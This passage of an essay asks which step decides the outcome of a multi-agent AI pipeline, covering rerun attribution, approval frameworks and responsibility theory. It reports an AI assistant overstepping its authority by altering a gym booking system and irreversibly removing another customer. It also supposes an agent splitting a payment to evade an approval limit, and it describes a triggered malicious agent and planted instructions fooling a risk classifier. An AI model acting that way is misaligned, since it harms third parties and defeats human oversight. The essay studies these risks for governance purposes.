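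They applied these definitions to 47 failed attempts by one coding agent to fix software bugs, using 15,576 reruns. The point of no return came a median of six steps after the largest drop. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success declined gradually and no single step accounted for half of the loss, so the largest drop was a poor summary of those runs.

The measurements can still be useful when no single step stands out. Shen and colleagues identified 30 runs in which, at step 7 on average, a fresh start looked clearly better than continuing. They made 240 real restarts using the steps that remained, and 39 per cent succeeded, compared with an estimated 26 per cent for continuing. An estimate of a run's remaining chances is more useful for deciding when to abandon it than knowing the original mistake, but a developer who wants to fix the agent needs to know what the original mistake was.

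### Failures that take two steps

Some failures happen only when two steps both go wrong. For example, a subagent misreads the purchase date, and an employee overlooks the correct date on the approval screen. Correcting either step would have prevented the refund, so testing one step at a time makes each look fully responsible.

Shah divides the credit with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result among contributors. Let *v*(*S*) be the probability of a bad outcome when the steps in the set *S* are held at what they actually did and all the others are redrawn. For a run with *n* steps, the credit of step *i* is

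φ<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*S*</sub> [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum covers every set *S* that does not contain *i*. This is the average amount by which fixing step *i* raises the risk, over all the orders in which one could fix the steps.

Shah's test had two steps that caused a failure only together, and a third that did nothing. The expected total credit was 0.91, which implies that each of the first two steps went wrong 30 per cent of the time when redrawn. With both redrawn, the risk of failure is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Fixing one step at its bad value raises the risk to 0.30, and fixing the other as well raises it to 1. A step adds 0.21 if it is fixed first and 0.70 if it is fixed second, an average of 0.455. The software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for the third. Rerunning forward from each step would give effects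 of 0.91 and 0.70, which add up to far more than 0.91.

A developer cannot tell from equal credit how many steps need fixing. Suppose the subagent misreads the date and the main agent also applies an old rule that allowed refunds at any time. Either mistake alone would produce the wrong refund, so the shop has to fix both. The Shapley value splits the credit equally here, as it does when fixing either step would be enough.

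Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, therefore search for the smallest sets of repairs that restore success. In 24 small arithmetic tasks with planted errors, their method found every such set, while repairing one message at a time missed all the cases that needed two repairs. The method requires a correct version of each corrupted message, which developers of a real pipeline often lack. The definition of a decisive error can also fail when a task needs two repairs. If two independent mistakes each guarantee failure and the rerun leaves one in place, the task still fails after the other is corrected, so no step counts as the decisive error.

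### Reviewing plans and checking hand-offs

If early steps settle many outcomes, some checks belong well before the commit boundary. In 35 of the 47 coding failures, the largest drop in rerun successes came at or before the agent's first edit. Most of these steps were ordinary reads. In one run, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of a program, and successes in reruns fell from 9 of 32 to none. A gate that examines only changes would not have examined that search.

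Plan review can catch such a mistake if it comes after the agent has explored the problem and the reviewer sees the evidence for the agent's diagnosis. A list of proposed edits is not enough, because each edit may follow sensibly from a wrong diagnosis. Wang, Wen and colleagues used a language model to trace errors through 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026). In 37 of the 88 runs that also had human labels, the model placed the origin of the error before the step people had labelled as decisive, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption.

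In the invented refund figures, however, the risk of a wrong refund was still only 15 per cent after the plan. The natural place for a check is the hand-off after step 3, where the subagent could return the purchase date, the record it came from and the rule it applied, and a program could compare them before the main agent drafts anything. This takes one extra lookup and would catch the error before the case reaches the employee.

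In 68 of the 95 runs Wang and colleagues examined, agents had evidence that contradicted the error before the failure became visible, but they acted on it in only seven. In ten runs, the problem began when a manager agent gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task. According to the annotating model's labels, an independent reviewer who read the unused evidence could have addressed the problem in 74 per cent of the runs, and a fixed statement of the task and its limits could have done so in 67 per cent. Nobody reran the systems with these controls, so the percentages suggest where to look but do not measure how many failures the controls would prevent.

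A check on the final answer may miss this kind of early settling. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) points out that an agent can settle on one reading of a task and then build a coherent run on it, whether or not the reading is right. Repeating the run and comparing the answers does not solve the problem, because a confidently wrong agent can give the same wrong answer each time.

To rerun the pipeline from a hand-off, a developer also needs logs of everything the receiving agent saw, including tool results, and not just the final request and its approval. The developer needs a way to restore the files and records as they were at the hand-off. Payments and messages have to go to a simulated service, or each rerun will have real effects.

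### Causing a failure without being at fault

Critics object that a step can cause an outcome without being at fault. Suppose the subagent reads the purchase date correctly, but the order record is wrong because the shop damaged it while moving to a new database. The subagent's report made the difference, since there would have been no refund if it had reported "not eligible", but the report was faithful to the record.

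Redrawing handles this case well. The subagent would give the same report every time, so the risk would already be high in reruns from step 1 and would not jump at step 3. But suppose the shop has two order records, one damaged and one correct, and the subagent may consult either. In the failed run, it opened the damaged one and reported its date faithfully. Reruns would show a large jump at step 3, although the subagent made no mistake.

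*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a 2026 guide, describes a similar chain in software work. A planning agent chooses an obsolete interface, a coding agent implements it faithfully, and a verifier reports that the parts do not fit together. The planner is the first suspect, but responsibility may move again if its documentation was out of date. The guide adds that the verifier should not be held responsible for a check that nobody assigned to it.

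The counterfactual test alone does not distinguish an agent that wrote a bad plan from the agent that executed it. Some methods for failure attribution, the task of identifying the agent and step responsible for a failed run, therefore add rules for such cases. *VerifyMAS* (2026) excludes agents that only followed a faulty agent's instructions, unless their own actions contributed to the failure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses similar rules to separate the two agents when several repairs would each rescue a run.

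The best reply to the objection is to accept that settling an outcome is different from being at fault for it. By finding the step that settled the outcome, a developer can learn where a different choice would have mattered, but establishing fault takes a further argument about what the agent was supposed to do. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) presents an auditing system that separates the two. Its reports follow the law of negligence and state which duties applied, who breached them, whether the breach made a difference, and what harm resulted. An agent that faithfully passes on someone else's content is labeled a "conduit".

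Du and Chen also show why causing an outcome must be kept separate from being at fault for it. A malicious agent can follow the rule "if this other agent sends a message, issue the harmful command, and otherwise behave". The innocent agent's message then becomes a cause of the harm, because the harm would not have occurred without it. A system that equated the two would let attackers shift the blame onto agents that had followed every rule. Audita finds an agent culpable only if its own recorded conduct breached a registered duty. This protects the innocent agent, but someone must have written the duties down beforehand.

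*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility that someone should expect to bear, given what they know. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) illustrates this with ten marksmen, none of whom knows which one has the only live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a blame of 1/10.

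The employee in the refund example is in a similar position. Rejecting the refund would have stopped it, so the click was a cause in the full sense. But if the employee reasonably believed that one in 50 such requests was wrong, and nothing on the screen gave a reason to suspect this one, the employee's degree of blame under this definition is 0.02.

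## The view that the decision lies where a person authorises the action

The third view places the decision at the step where an entitled person authorises the action, even if that step hardly changed the odds of the outcome. On this view, the employee who approved the wrong refund made the decision, because the shop had given nobody else in the pipeline the right to grant one, though the employee may bear very little blame for it.

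A decision in this sense commits an organisation to something, such as a payment or a disclosure, and software has no standing of its own to do so. The subagent's report of "eligible" heavily influenced the refund, but even a correct report would not have authorised it. Zhou and Zhang make the same distinction for information that an agent finds during a run. A retrieved document can supply facts, and a trusted directory can help identify the right recipient, but neither can approve a further disclosure. They also distinguish the tools an agent can call from the effects it is allowed to produce. If an agent with access to the payment service paid a refund that nobody had authorised, on this view the shop made no decision, although it might still be legally bound by the payment.

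The view is also practical, because an organisation can name the person who approves, train that person and record each approval, whereas it may need hundreds of reruns to find the step that settled an outcome. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, holds that organisations and the people who oversee agents remain accountable for what the agents do. In one of its case studies, agents at a private bank owned by OCBC read tax and property documents and draft a memo on the source of a client's wealth. OCBC gives the agents no authority to decide, and designated staff validate the memo. The draft may largely determine what the staff conclude, but on this view the bank decides when they sign off.

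However, official guidance also uses the word "decision" for what agents do. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, describes agents as relying on a model to "make decisions and take actions", and IMDA uses similar language. The third view is therefore best understood as a claim about authority. Someone who holds it can accept that the agent chose the refund but deny that the agent had the right to grant it.

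In *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, Cheng and Cheng (2026) argue that decision authority begins to shift from people towards the agent as it becomes able to act alone. They distinguish systems in which a person decides with an AI's help from systems in which the AI drives the process and a person intervenes occasionally. A defender of the third view would answer that someone chose the conditions under which the agent can act without asking, and that this choice authorised those actions.

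### Which actions need approval

Recent frameworks mostly recommend that people approve actions that are risky or hard to undo. IMDA lists four triggers for approval: high stakes, irreversibility, unusual behaviour (such as a delivery route twice as long as the median) and limits that users set for themselves. ASD (2026) recommends approval for high-impact or sensitive actions, and Australia's Digital Transformation Agency asks government bodies for human review at key stages. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guide for customers of Amazon's cloud services, sets out tiers of risk. The table also includes the approval mechanisms of Anthropic and OpenAI described earlier.

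| Source | What a person approves or reviews | When |
|---|---|---|
| IMDA | High-stakes or irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything beyond the user's own limits | Before the action, or before a complex plan starts |
| ASD | High-impact or sensitive actions | At the action |
| Digital Transformation Agency | Outcomes at key stages, with a way to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions | During the run |
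| AWS | Any change to data, with stricter approval for payments, deletions and outside messages | Before the action, or in advance for routine operations |
| OpenAI's agent toolkit | Tool calls that the developer has marked | Before the tool runs |
| Anthropic's Claude Code | The whole plan, if the user chooses that mode | Before the first action |

AWS's baseline lets an agent read without approval, which is reasonable for a file on the same computer but less so for a web search, since the query can disclose private data. ASD's joint guidance with partner agencies treats this risk separately. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it calls for human approval where errors could have serious consequences, "such as system resets, network egress or deletion of critical records". Network egress means data leaving the organisation's network. Similarly, CodeBuddy, a programming agent that Tencent describes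 in IMDA's framework, reads files freely but asks before it makes a network request.

Something also has to sort actions into these tiers. AWS advises against letting a language model make the final choice of tier if it has read the same untrusted material as the agent, because planted text could cause it to mark a dangerous request as low-risk. Fixed rules should determine the tier, although a model can recommend one.

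OWASP (2025), a non-profit organisation for software security, lists ten risks for agentic applications, two of which bear directly on the third view. In identity and privilege abuse, an agent acts with authority that nobody meant to give it, for instance through leaked credentials. In human-agent trust exploitation, as Palo Alto Networks summarises it, attackers use deception or emotional manipulation to exploit people's excessive trust in an agent's output. The second risk is harder for this view to deal with, because a deceived employee leaves the same record of approval as a well-informed one.

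### Approving a plan, an action or a standing permission

A person who approves a plan sees the intended steps but none of their results. IMDA suggests letting the reviewer edit the plan, since a yes-or-no choice is too crude for a complex task. The reviewer can then change how the agent pursues the goal, for instance by ruling out the outside processing service in Zhou and Zhang's report example.

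One remedy for later changes of plan is to derive the agent's permissions from the approved plan. Zhou and Zhang describe MiniScope, a system that selects permissions to cover a proposed plan. If the permissions cover nothing else, the agent must request further permission before it can depart from the plan.

A person who approves a single action sees the operation and its inputs. In one of Amazon's agent services, for example, the agent pauses and the application shows the user the function's name and input values. These details may mean little to someone who cannot read the command. When CodeBuddy proposes a long command to copy a database, it explains in plain language that the command will make a compressed backup, ask for a password and leave the original database unchanged. Such explanations help, but one written by a model can repeat the model's misunderstanding of the command.

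With a standing permission, the person sees only a rule, and later actions that fit the rule go ahead without further approval. AWS points out that the person then exercises judgement when granting the permission rather than when the action occurs. It advises limiting each grant to a particular command, resource or pattern of inputs, excluding the riskiest operations or asking for confirmation again at intervals, and making every grant easy to revoke. It also advises against approving all future operations of one type without limits, since nobody would then oversee that type.

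In CodeBuddy, approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval to run a shell command can be permanent for a project or command, even though a shell command can do far more damage than an edit. CodeBuddy can prompt the user again when a permitted command appears in a suspicious form. Tencent gives the example of a command that a developer allowed for fetching documentation and that later also writes an unexpected file.

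Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses a standing permission for its monthly payroll. Before each cycle, the human resources director signs a credential that states which employee records the agent may use, the rates for government contributions, the permitted types and sizes of expense claim, and a ceiling for the total bank transfer. Protected hardware checks every action against these terms and blocks any outside them. The director never has to look at the individual payments. If an employee files a false claim of a permitted type and size, and the agent fails to catch it, the payment goes out under the director's authorization.

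On the third view, the director authorised payments within those terms and is answerable for the terms, but it would be a stretch to say the director decided to pay the false claim.

### How a buyer authorises an agent's purchase

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for purchases by agents, shows both kinds of authorization in detail. Google has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body, where working groups will continue to develop the standard. The rules depend on whether the buyer is present at the moment of purchase. If so, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out roughly these steps:

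1. The shopping agent assembles a cart, and the merchant signs the resulting checkout, which fixes the items and the price.
2. A trusted screen shows the buyer this exact checkout and the payment. Ordinary code must run the screen, with no language model involved.
3. The buyer confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and the screen produces two signed documents called mandates. The Checkout Mandate tells the merchant what the buyer has agreed to buy. The Payment Mandate tells the payment companies what the buyer has agreed to pay.
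4. Each company checks its mandate before the sale goes through. Both mandates contain a code calculated from the same checkout, so nobody can attach the payment to a different cart.

Here, the buyer's approval comes just before the commit boundary and covers the exact effect, so the third view and the last-step view nearly agree.

When the buyer is absent, authorisation comes before the final choice of purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a buyer who asks for a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The agent first states its interpretation of the request. The buyer then signs *open* mandates, which contain limits instead of a finished cart, and leaves. The limits can cover the merchant, the acceptable items, the price range, the means of payment and the dates. For repeated purchases, they can also set a frequency and a total budget. Each open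 mandate specifies the agent's cryptographic key, so another agent cannot use the mandate.

When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs *closed* mandates for that purchase with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies check the agent's signature, the buyer's earlier authorisation and every limit, and they must refuse if they don't recognise a limit. In one documentation sample, the open mandates last an hour and allow one pair of limited-edition shoes from one merchant for up to $200. The agent signs a checkout for $199 nineteen seconds later. An earlier version of AP2 named the two kinds of authorisation after what the buyer signs, either an intention (the Intent Mandate) or a cart (the Cart Mandate).

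The buyer therefore authorises the purchase earlier, by setting limits, and the agent chooses within them. In another sample, the buyer's limits allow either a red or a blue pair of shoes. If the agent buys the red pair, the buyer has authorised the purchase and the agent has chosen the colour. That division seems acceptable when the buyer doesn't mind which colour the agent picks, but it is harder to accept when the limits leave out something the buyer cares about.

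The documentation's other example is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price limit is easy to write down and check. "Close to the main stage" has to become a list of acceptable tickets or a new kind of limit that a program can evaluate. The shopping agent drafts the mandate, so its reading of the phrase goes into the document the buyer signs. If the mandate lists seats at the back and the buyer does not notice, the purchase will pass every check. The merchant can bring the buyer back to confirm if it is unsure whether an offer meets the buyer's needs, but a precise list of seats gives it little reason to be unsure.

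AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably stop attackers from planting instructions for an agent, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. The signed limits cap the damage, but they don't prevent a bad purchase within the cap, which would carry the buyer's genuine authorization.

The signature may not be the buyer's. In one of the two arrangements AP2 describes, the company that provides the agent signs after obtaining the buyer's consent on its own screen, and merchants rely on that company to have done this properly. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts are evidence of what the buyer saw, but they cannot establish whether the buyer read it.

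### What a subagent inherits

An authorised agent often passes part of the work to a subagent, which needs some authority of its own. IMDA advises that an agent's permissions generally be narrow, time-limited and non-transferable, and that nobody be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. If an employee may grant refunds of up to $100, an agent working for that employee should not be able to refund $500, even if the employee approves it.

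The main agent should therefore not hand its own credentials to the subagent. In the refund pipeline, the subagent needs permission to read one order record but not permission to pay. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that issue narrower credentials, with limits that a later holder cannot widen by delegating again. The cryptography protects whatever scope the system sets at the start, but in some of these systems a model helps to choose that scope. If the model chooses too broad a scope, every check will still enforce it.

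A subagent can inherit part of a person's authority, but not the power to approve on that person's behalf. Its report of "eligible" is evidence for the main agent, and an employee who treats it as somebody else's approval has misunderstood it. Displaying "eligible" next to a green tick would make this mistake more likely.

Withdrawing authority is more complicated than granting it, because a subagent can keep working after the main agent has changed its plan. VERA, a system Zhou and Zhang also discuss, records each delegation as a link in a network, and a person can revoke a single link. If two employees share a lookup agent and one withdraws permission, the agent keeps its access through the other. This is sensible, but the log then has to record which employee each lookup was for. IMDA asks organisations to record the capacity in which an agent acts for a similar reason. It acknowledges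 that current identity systems are poorly suited to agents that serve several people with different permissions, and to agents that create other agents.

AP2 does not yet settle the matter for payments. Its designers believe one shopping agent could pass a mandate to another, but the current version leaves out the rules for doing so.

### Finding the right approver

The user of an application does not always have the authority to approve its actions. AWS recommends a simple confirmation prompt when the user is also the proper approver, and a separate approval process when the two roles differ. In the refund pipeline, the user is the customer, so a confirmation prompt in the customer's chat window would let customers approve their own refunds.

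Cheng and Cheng propose taking approval out of the individual applications and running it as a shared service. A refund of $800 might pass through their design as follows:

1. The amount exceeds a threshold, so the agent sends the service a request with the state of the task, the proposed refund, its confidence and the rules that apply.
2. The service looks up who currently holds the relevant role. For a large payment, that might be a manager in the employee's reporting line, and for a question about regulation, a compliance officer.
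3. It contacts that person through a suitable channel, such as a chat message for an urgent case or email for a routine one.
4. The manager approves, rejects or corrects the proposal, and the agent continues on that basis.

Because the service looks up the role during the run, the company can reorganise without changing every agent. But if its records still list a manager who has moved to another department, the service will send the request to that manager, who no longer has the authority to answer it.

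The manager may also not answer. AWS advises setting a time limit, after which the system contacts a second reviewer, escalates to management or falls back on a safe option, usually blocking the operation. IMDA likewise recommends refusing by default when supervisors are unreachable or when an agent attempts a new kind of action that no approval policy covers. According to AWS, the log should include the reviewer's identity, the times of the request and the answer, the operation, the decision and any escalation.

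A shared service also collects every answer in one place, so organisations can use the answers to decide how much approval they need. Cheng and Cheng suggest that repeated approval of similar actions may mean that the agent can safely take them alone. IMDA treats a low rejection rate as a possible sign that reviewers are approving without looking. If employees approve 99 refunds out of 100, either explanation could be right. To find out which, the shop would have to check the purchase dates in a sample of approved refunds against its rules.

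### Approving what the screen did not show

The main objection to the third view is that people can authorise only what they see and understand. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant whose user wanted gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The user had authorised the goal but never approved these means.

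After the incident, ASD (2026) advised people to avoid giving agents broad access and to have a person review and approve the agents' actions. An approval prompt might have stopped the assistant. But even if the user had read the prompt carefully and clicked yes, the removal would still have been unauthorised, because the user had no right to give away the other customer's place on the list. An approval can fail because the person doesn't know enough or because they have no right to give it. Better information fixes only the first problem, and the second requires sending the request to the gym or blocking it.

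The employee in the refund example had the right to approve but lacked the purchase date. Defenders of the third view reply that such cases call for better approvals, and the frameworks suggest many ways to improve them. AWS recommends storing the proposed action, its sources, its likely consequences and the agent's reasoning before notifying the reviewer, with the key factors highlighted. IMDA prefers short requests with a clear statement of the risk, rather than long logs. For the riskiest actions, it suggests asking the reviewer to write down a reason. For the refund, a useful screen would show the purchase date from the order record, the shop's time limit and a warning that the two conflict. The agent's reasoning would be a poor substitute because it relies on the subagent's report, and IMDA cautions that a model's stated reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did.

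More information does not always help the person approving an action. IMDA notes that people who program by telling an agent what they want may lack the expertise to judge the resulting code. They need a different reviewer or an agent with fewer permissions. Even a qualified reviewer has limited attention, and AWS warns that sending every action for review leads people to approve without checking. How well people handle approval prompts has to be measured, since it cannot be inferred from good design alone.

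The reply also changes the view it defends. If every click by a person authorised to approve refunds counts as a decision, the deciding step is easy to find in the log, but a shop could turn any of its mistakes into an employee's decision by adding a button. If only an informed approval counts, the log has to record what the screen showed as well as the employee's answer. The employee's click then looks like an approval in form only. Nobody with the relevant facts authorised that refund, and the shop should question whoever designed the screen and chose what to leave out.

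## The view that no single step makes the decision

People who hold the fourth view think the refund resulted from many smaller decisions, some made before the run began, and that nothing in the pipeline makes one of them *the* decision. For example, somebody left the purchase date off the approval screen long before the customer complained. If the screen had shown the date, the employee might have refused the refund. On this view, an observer who names one decision has chosen it for a purpose, such as finding a bug or somebody to blame.

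*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) describes the structure behind this view. An agent receives a goal, divides it into parts, assigns them to subagents, evaluates the results and may assign more work. Over time, these steps form a directed acyclic graph, a set of points joined by arrows that never lead back to an earlier point. Each point is a smaller decision with its own inputs, reasoning and output, and the arrows show which decisions fed into others.

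The refund's graph has more points than the list of six steps shows. The main agent decided what to ask the subagent. The subagent decided which record to open, what the date meant and when it had read enough. The main agent then treated one word as sufficient evidence, and the employee treated a name and an amount as sufficient. Each had different information, and none of them had all of it.

An agent's small decisions also affect one another. When Wu and colleagues let the decision model Jev take over several of an agent's judgements at once, the gains from taking over each one alone did not reliably predict the combined result, because the judgements could support or disrupt each other. The influence of a small decision therefore depends on the other decisions as well as on its own step.

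### Observers who disagree

If naming the deciding step is partly a choice, competent observers should sometimes choose differently. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts independently marked the steps that led to failure in 289 runs of multi-agent systems. They differed in up to about 60 per cent of cases, often because they had different ideas of what a correct run would look like. One expert might expect the agents to search the web first, for instance, while another would accept starting with code. In the refund run, an observer who thinks subagents should always return their evidence would mark the main agent's instruction as a failure, but one who accepts verdicts without evidence would mark only the misreading.

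Some answers are still better than others. For example, In and colleagues rank steps by the share of experts who marked them, and they count a step as a failure from any perspective if all three experts marked it. But the experts were looking for mistakes, and two people can agree about every mistake in a run and still disagree about which step made the decision.

Organisation researchers met the same difficulty decades earlier. In *Opening up Decision Making*, Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues (1995) define a decision as a commitment to action and argue that decisions are often only "constructs in the eyes of the observer". In most earlier studies, researchers started with an action, such as buying a computer, assumed that somebody had decided on it beforehand, and looked for the moment of decision. They usually found one, but they tended to study bureaucratic organisations, where the rules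 require a formal decision before anyone acts.

Langley and colleagues repeat a story once told around Europe about a large carmaker whose managers hired consultants to find out who had decided to introduce a major new model. Somebody may have decided, or perhaps one person made a clay model of a speculative design, another saw what it would mean for the engineering, and the new car resulted from thousands of small choices about bumpers, assembly lines and advertising. Langley and colleagues call this accumulation "snowballing".

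Another of their examples fits the fourth view less well. A company announces a new factory, and the board minutes record the decision, but the owner may have made up her mind six months earlier on a visit to the site. If so, she decided at a particular moment, and the minutes record the wrong one. An approval log can mislead in the same way. The procedure requires a click, so the log will contain one whether or not anybody committed to anything by clicking.

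### Three breaks

Solozobov's argument began with a record format for financial fraud systems. The format assumes a bounded event, in which data goes in, a model or a set of rules processes it, and an answer comes out. A useful record needs six kinds of evidence, including the context, the logic, the thresholds and any human override. Without extra equipment, a system of fixed rules produces five of the six in full, a system that combines rules with a learned model produces three, a learned model with human reviewers produces one, and language-model agents that delegate to one another produce none. These ratings come from analyzing the four designs, not from testing working systems, and simpler agents with fixed tools may do better.

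Solozobov attributes the gap to three breaks. One is *decision diffusion*, in which the decision spreads over the graph, so there is no single event to record.

*Evidence fragmentation* makes it hard to reconstruct how a decision was made. Each agent keeps its own log in its own format, often only for a short time, and no common identifier links the entries for one decision. The logs also tend to show what an agent did but not why it was allowed to. For the refund, the payment service may have logged an amount and the approval service a click, while the subagent's session, with the date it misread, no longer exists.

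The last break is *responsibility ambiguity*. The main agent is nominally in charge but has no record of how the subagent reached its report, while the subagent controls the lookup but has no information about what depends on it. Neither is in a good position to answer for the result, and there is still the question of which of the people involved should.

As a remedy, Solozobov proposes that every agent record the task it received, the limits it worked under, the constraints it checked and the tasks it handed on. Shared identifiers would link these records, and another mechanism would join them and look for gaps. The combined record would show which agent produced which part of the result. Nobody has built this yet. Solozobov expects it to partly supply four of the six kinds of evidence if every agent cooperates. An outside supplier's model may not cooperate, and an agent's account of its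 reasons may be false, so a program would have to check that account against what the agent did.

Solozobov considers it structurally impossible to attribute responsibility without such records. That seems too strong for a pipeline that one company runs itself. If the shop has saved every agent's inputs and can restore its order records, it can rerun the refund and find the jump in risk at the subagent's report. The claim is more convincing when another company runs the subagent and returns only the word "eligible". Better records would give the shop evidence of how the decision was spread over the graph, but the decision would still not belong to any single step.

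### Decisions made at configuration

Much of the graph lies outside the run. Before the customer wrote in, a manager had set the limit above which refunds need approval, a developer had told the main agent to ask for a verdict, a designer had laid out the approval screen, and the shop's owners had chosen to let software pay refunds at all. Each of these choices applies to thousands of runs, so a bad one can do far more damage than a misreading in a single run.

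Some evidence suggests that such choices matter in practice. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a survey, describes a study that sorted failures in more than 1,600 multi-agent runs into 14 types. The study found that flaws in system design and breakdowns in coordination did as much harm as the errors of individual models. A second study, of about 10,000 runs, found that a poorly specified plan did more damage than no plan. Sorting failures by type does not show that a better design would have prevented them, but the results suggest that looking only for the models' mistakes is too narrow.

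The rerun methods described earlier keep the instructions, permissions and limits fixed while they redraw a step, so they give these choices no credit or blame. Shapley credit divides the outcome among the steps of the run and leaves out the configuration for the same reason. To measure what the approval screen contributed, the shop would have to add the purchase date to the screen and run the whole pipeline again.

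### Forty refunds of 90 euros

Suppose the manager has set the approval limit at 100 euros, so smaller refunds go out automatically. Over a weekend, one customer reports forty faulty items, each in a separate message. The pipeline starts a new run for each message, finds each item eligible and refunds 90 euros. By Monday it has paid the customer 3,600 euros, and no employee has seen any of the requests.

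A check at the commit boundary would find a valid permission and an exact match for every payment. Repeating any one of the forty runs could change the total by only 90 euros. The manager authorised refunds of up to 100 euros, but it would be odd to say that the manager decided to pay one customer 3,600. Under each of the other three views, we can say what decided each 90-euro payment, but not what decided the 3,600-euro total.

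This matters even if every refund was correct. The shop wanted a person to check large amounts before they went out, but a large total went out unchecked. An agent could have produced the same payments by splitting one refund of 3,600 euros into forty parts to stay under the limit. Somebody would have to look at the requests behind the payments to distinguish the two cases.

The original refund is a weaker case for the fourth view, because most of the risk in the invented rerun figures came from the subagent's report. Real runs may or may not have one dominant step, and in most of the coding failures that Shen and colleagues reran, no single step stood out.

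### Many hands and the nearest person

In political theory, Thompson (1980) described the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*: so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. The usual responses were to hold responsible either the person at the top of the hierarchy or the whole group, and Thompson argued that both distort the idea of responsibility. Thompson proposed asking instead whether each person's conduct was a cause of the outcome, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Thompson thought that many hands made responsibility hard to assign, but did not conclude that nobody was responsible.

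In practice, blame often falls on the human operator closest to the machine, who may have had little control over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this operator to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, but this protects the technology's reputation rather than a person.

One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, though the plant's managers had also ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters. The operators did make the accident worse, much as the employee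 did approve the wrong refund, but other people had decided what information the operators and the employee would see.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver may have been watching a video and faced possible criminal charges. The car, a Volvo, had its own automatic braking, but this was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Investigators' findings suggested that the Volvo system would have stopped the car in time if it had been on. The decision to switch it off was made when the car was configured, and the driver could not undo it in the seconds before the crash.

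Blame does not always fall on the operator. When software errors in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, the press blamed the computer and patients sued the manufacturer. Investigators had already traced the fault over months of inquiry by the time the accidents became widely known. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly immediately after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated the design.

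### If everyone decided, who answers?

The obvious objection to the fourth view is that it lets everyone avoid responsibility. If a dozen contributors shared in the decision to issue the refund, each can blame the other eleven.

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that even when everyone follows the rules, a decision can take effect when nobody had both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. They call this a responsibility vacuum. Capacity here means enough time, attention and access to the original material to work out what the decision involved and how it might go wrong.

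Let *G* be the number of decisions that need approval each hour and *H* the number that a reviewer can properly verify. If a refund takes five minutes to check, *H* is 12. An agent that sends 60 refunds an hour for approval leaves the reviewer one minute for each. Once *G* exceeds *H* by a large enough factor, the reviewer still has the authority to approve decisions but can no longer verify them properly. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that extra automated checks can make this worse, because a busy reviewer will read a row of green ticks instead of the order record. Their argument is structural, and they did not measure any reviewers. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but how reviewers respond to more ticks would have to be tested. They propose making somebody responsible for a batch of decisions, or for the whole system.

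Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, points out a problem with the excuse that somebody else would have done it. If the excuse works for one person, it works for each of the others, so nobody would be responsible for an act that several people were ready to perform. Thompson therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of any other sufficient action. Ignorance also does not excuse people who should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. The manager should have known that a limit on single payments was likely to lead to many small ones, even without foreseeing this customer or this weekend.

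It also helps to describe the outcome precisely. Somebody chose a limit that did not apply to totals, even though nobody chose to pay 3,600 euros. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, similarly consider it "too quick" to conclude from joint action that individuals are not fully responsible.

### Measuring a share in the outcome

Responsibility can also come in degrees. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of responsibility of an action that helped to cause an outcome as

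1/(*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before this action becomes critical, meaning that the outcome would depend on it. An action that was not a cause has a degree of 0.

Their main example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets all eleven votes, one voter switching would not change the outcome. That vote becomes critical only if five others switch first, making the result 6–5. So *k* is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the result is already 6–5, every vote for the winner is critical, so *k* is 0 and each of those six voters has a degree of 1.

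These numbers are not shares of a fixed total, since the numbers for the six voters in the close election add up to 6. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that they are not probabilities either.

Now suppose the shop has both a program and an employee check each refund. The table shows the formula applied to these two checks and to the forty small refunds.

| Case | *k* | Degree of responsibility |
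|---|---|---|
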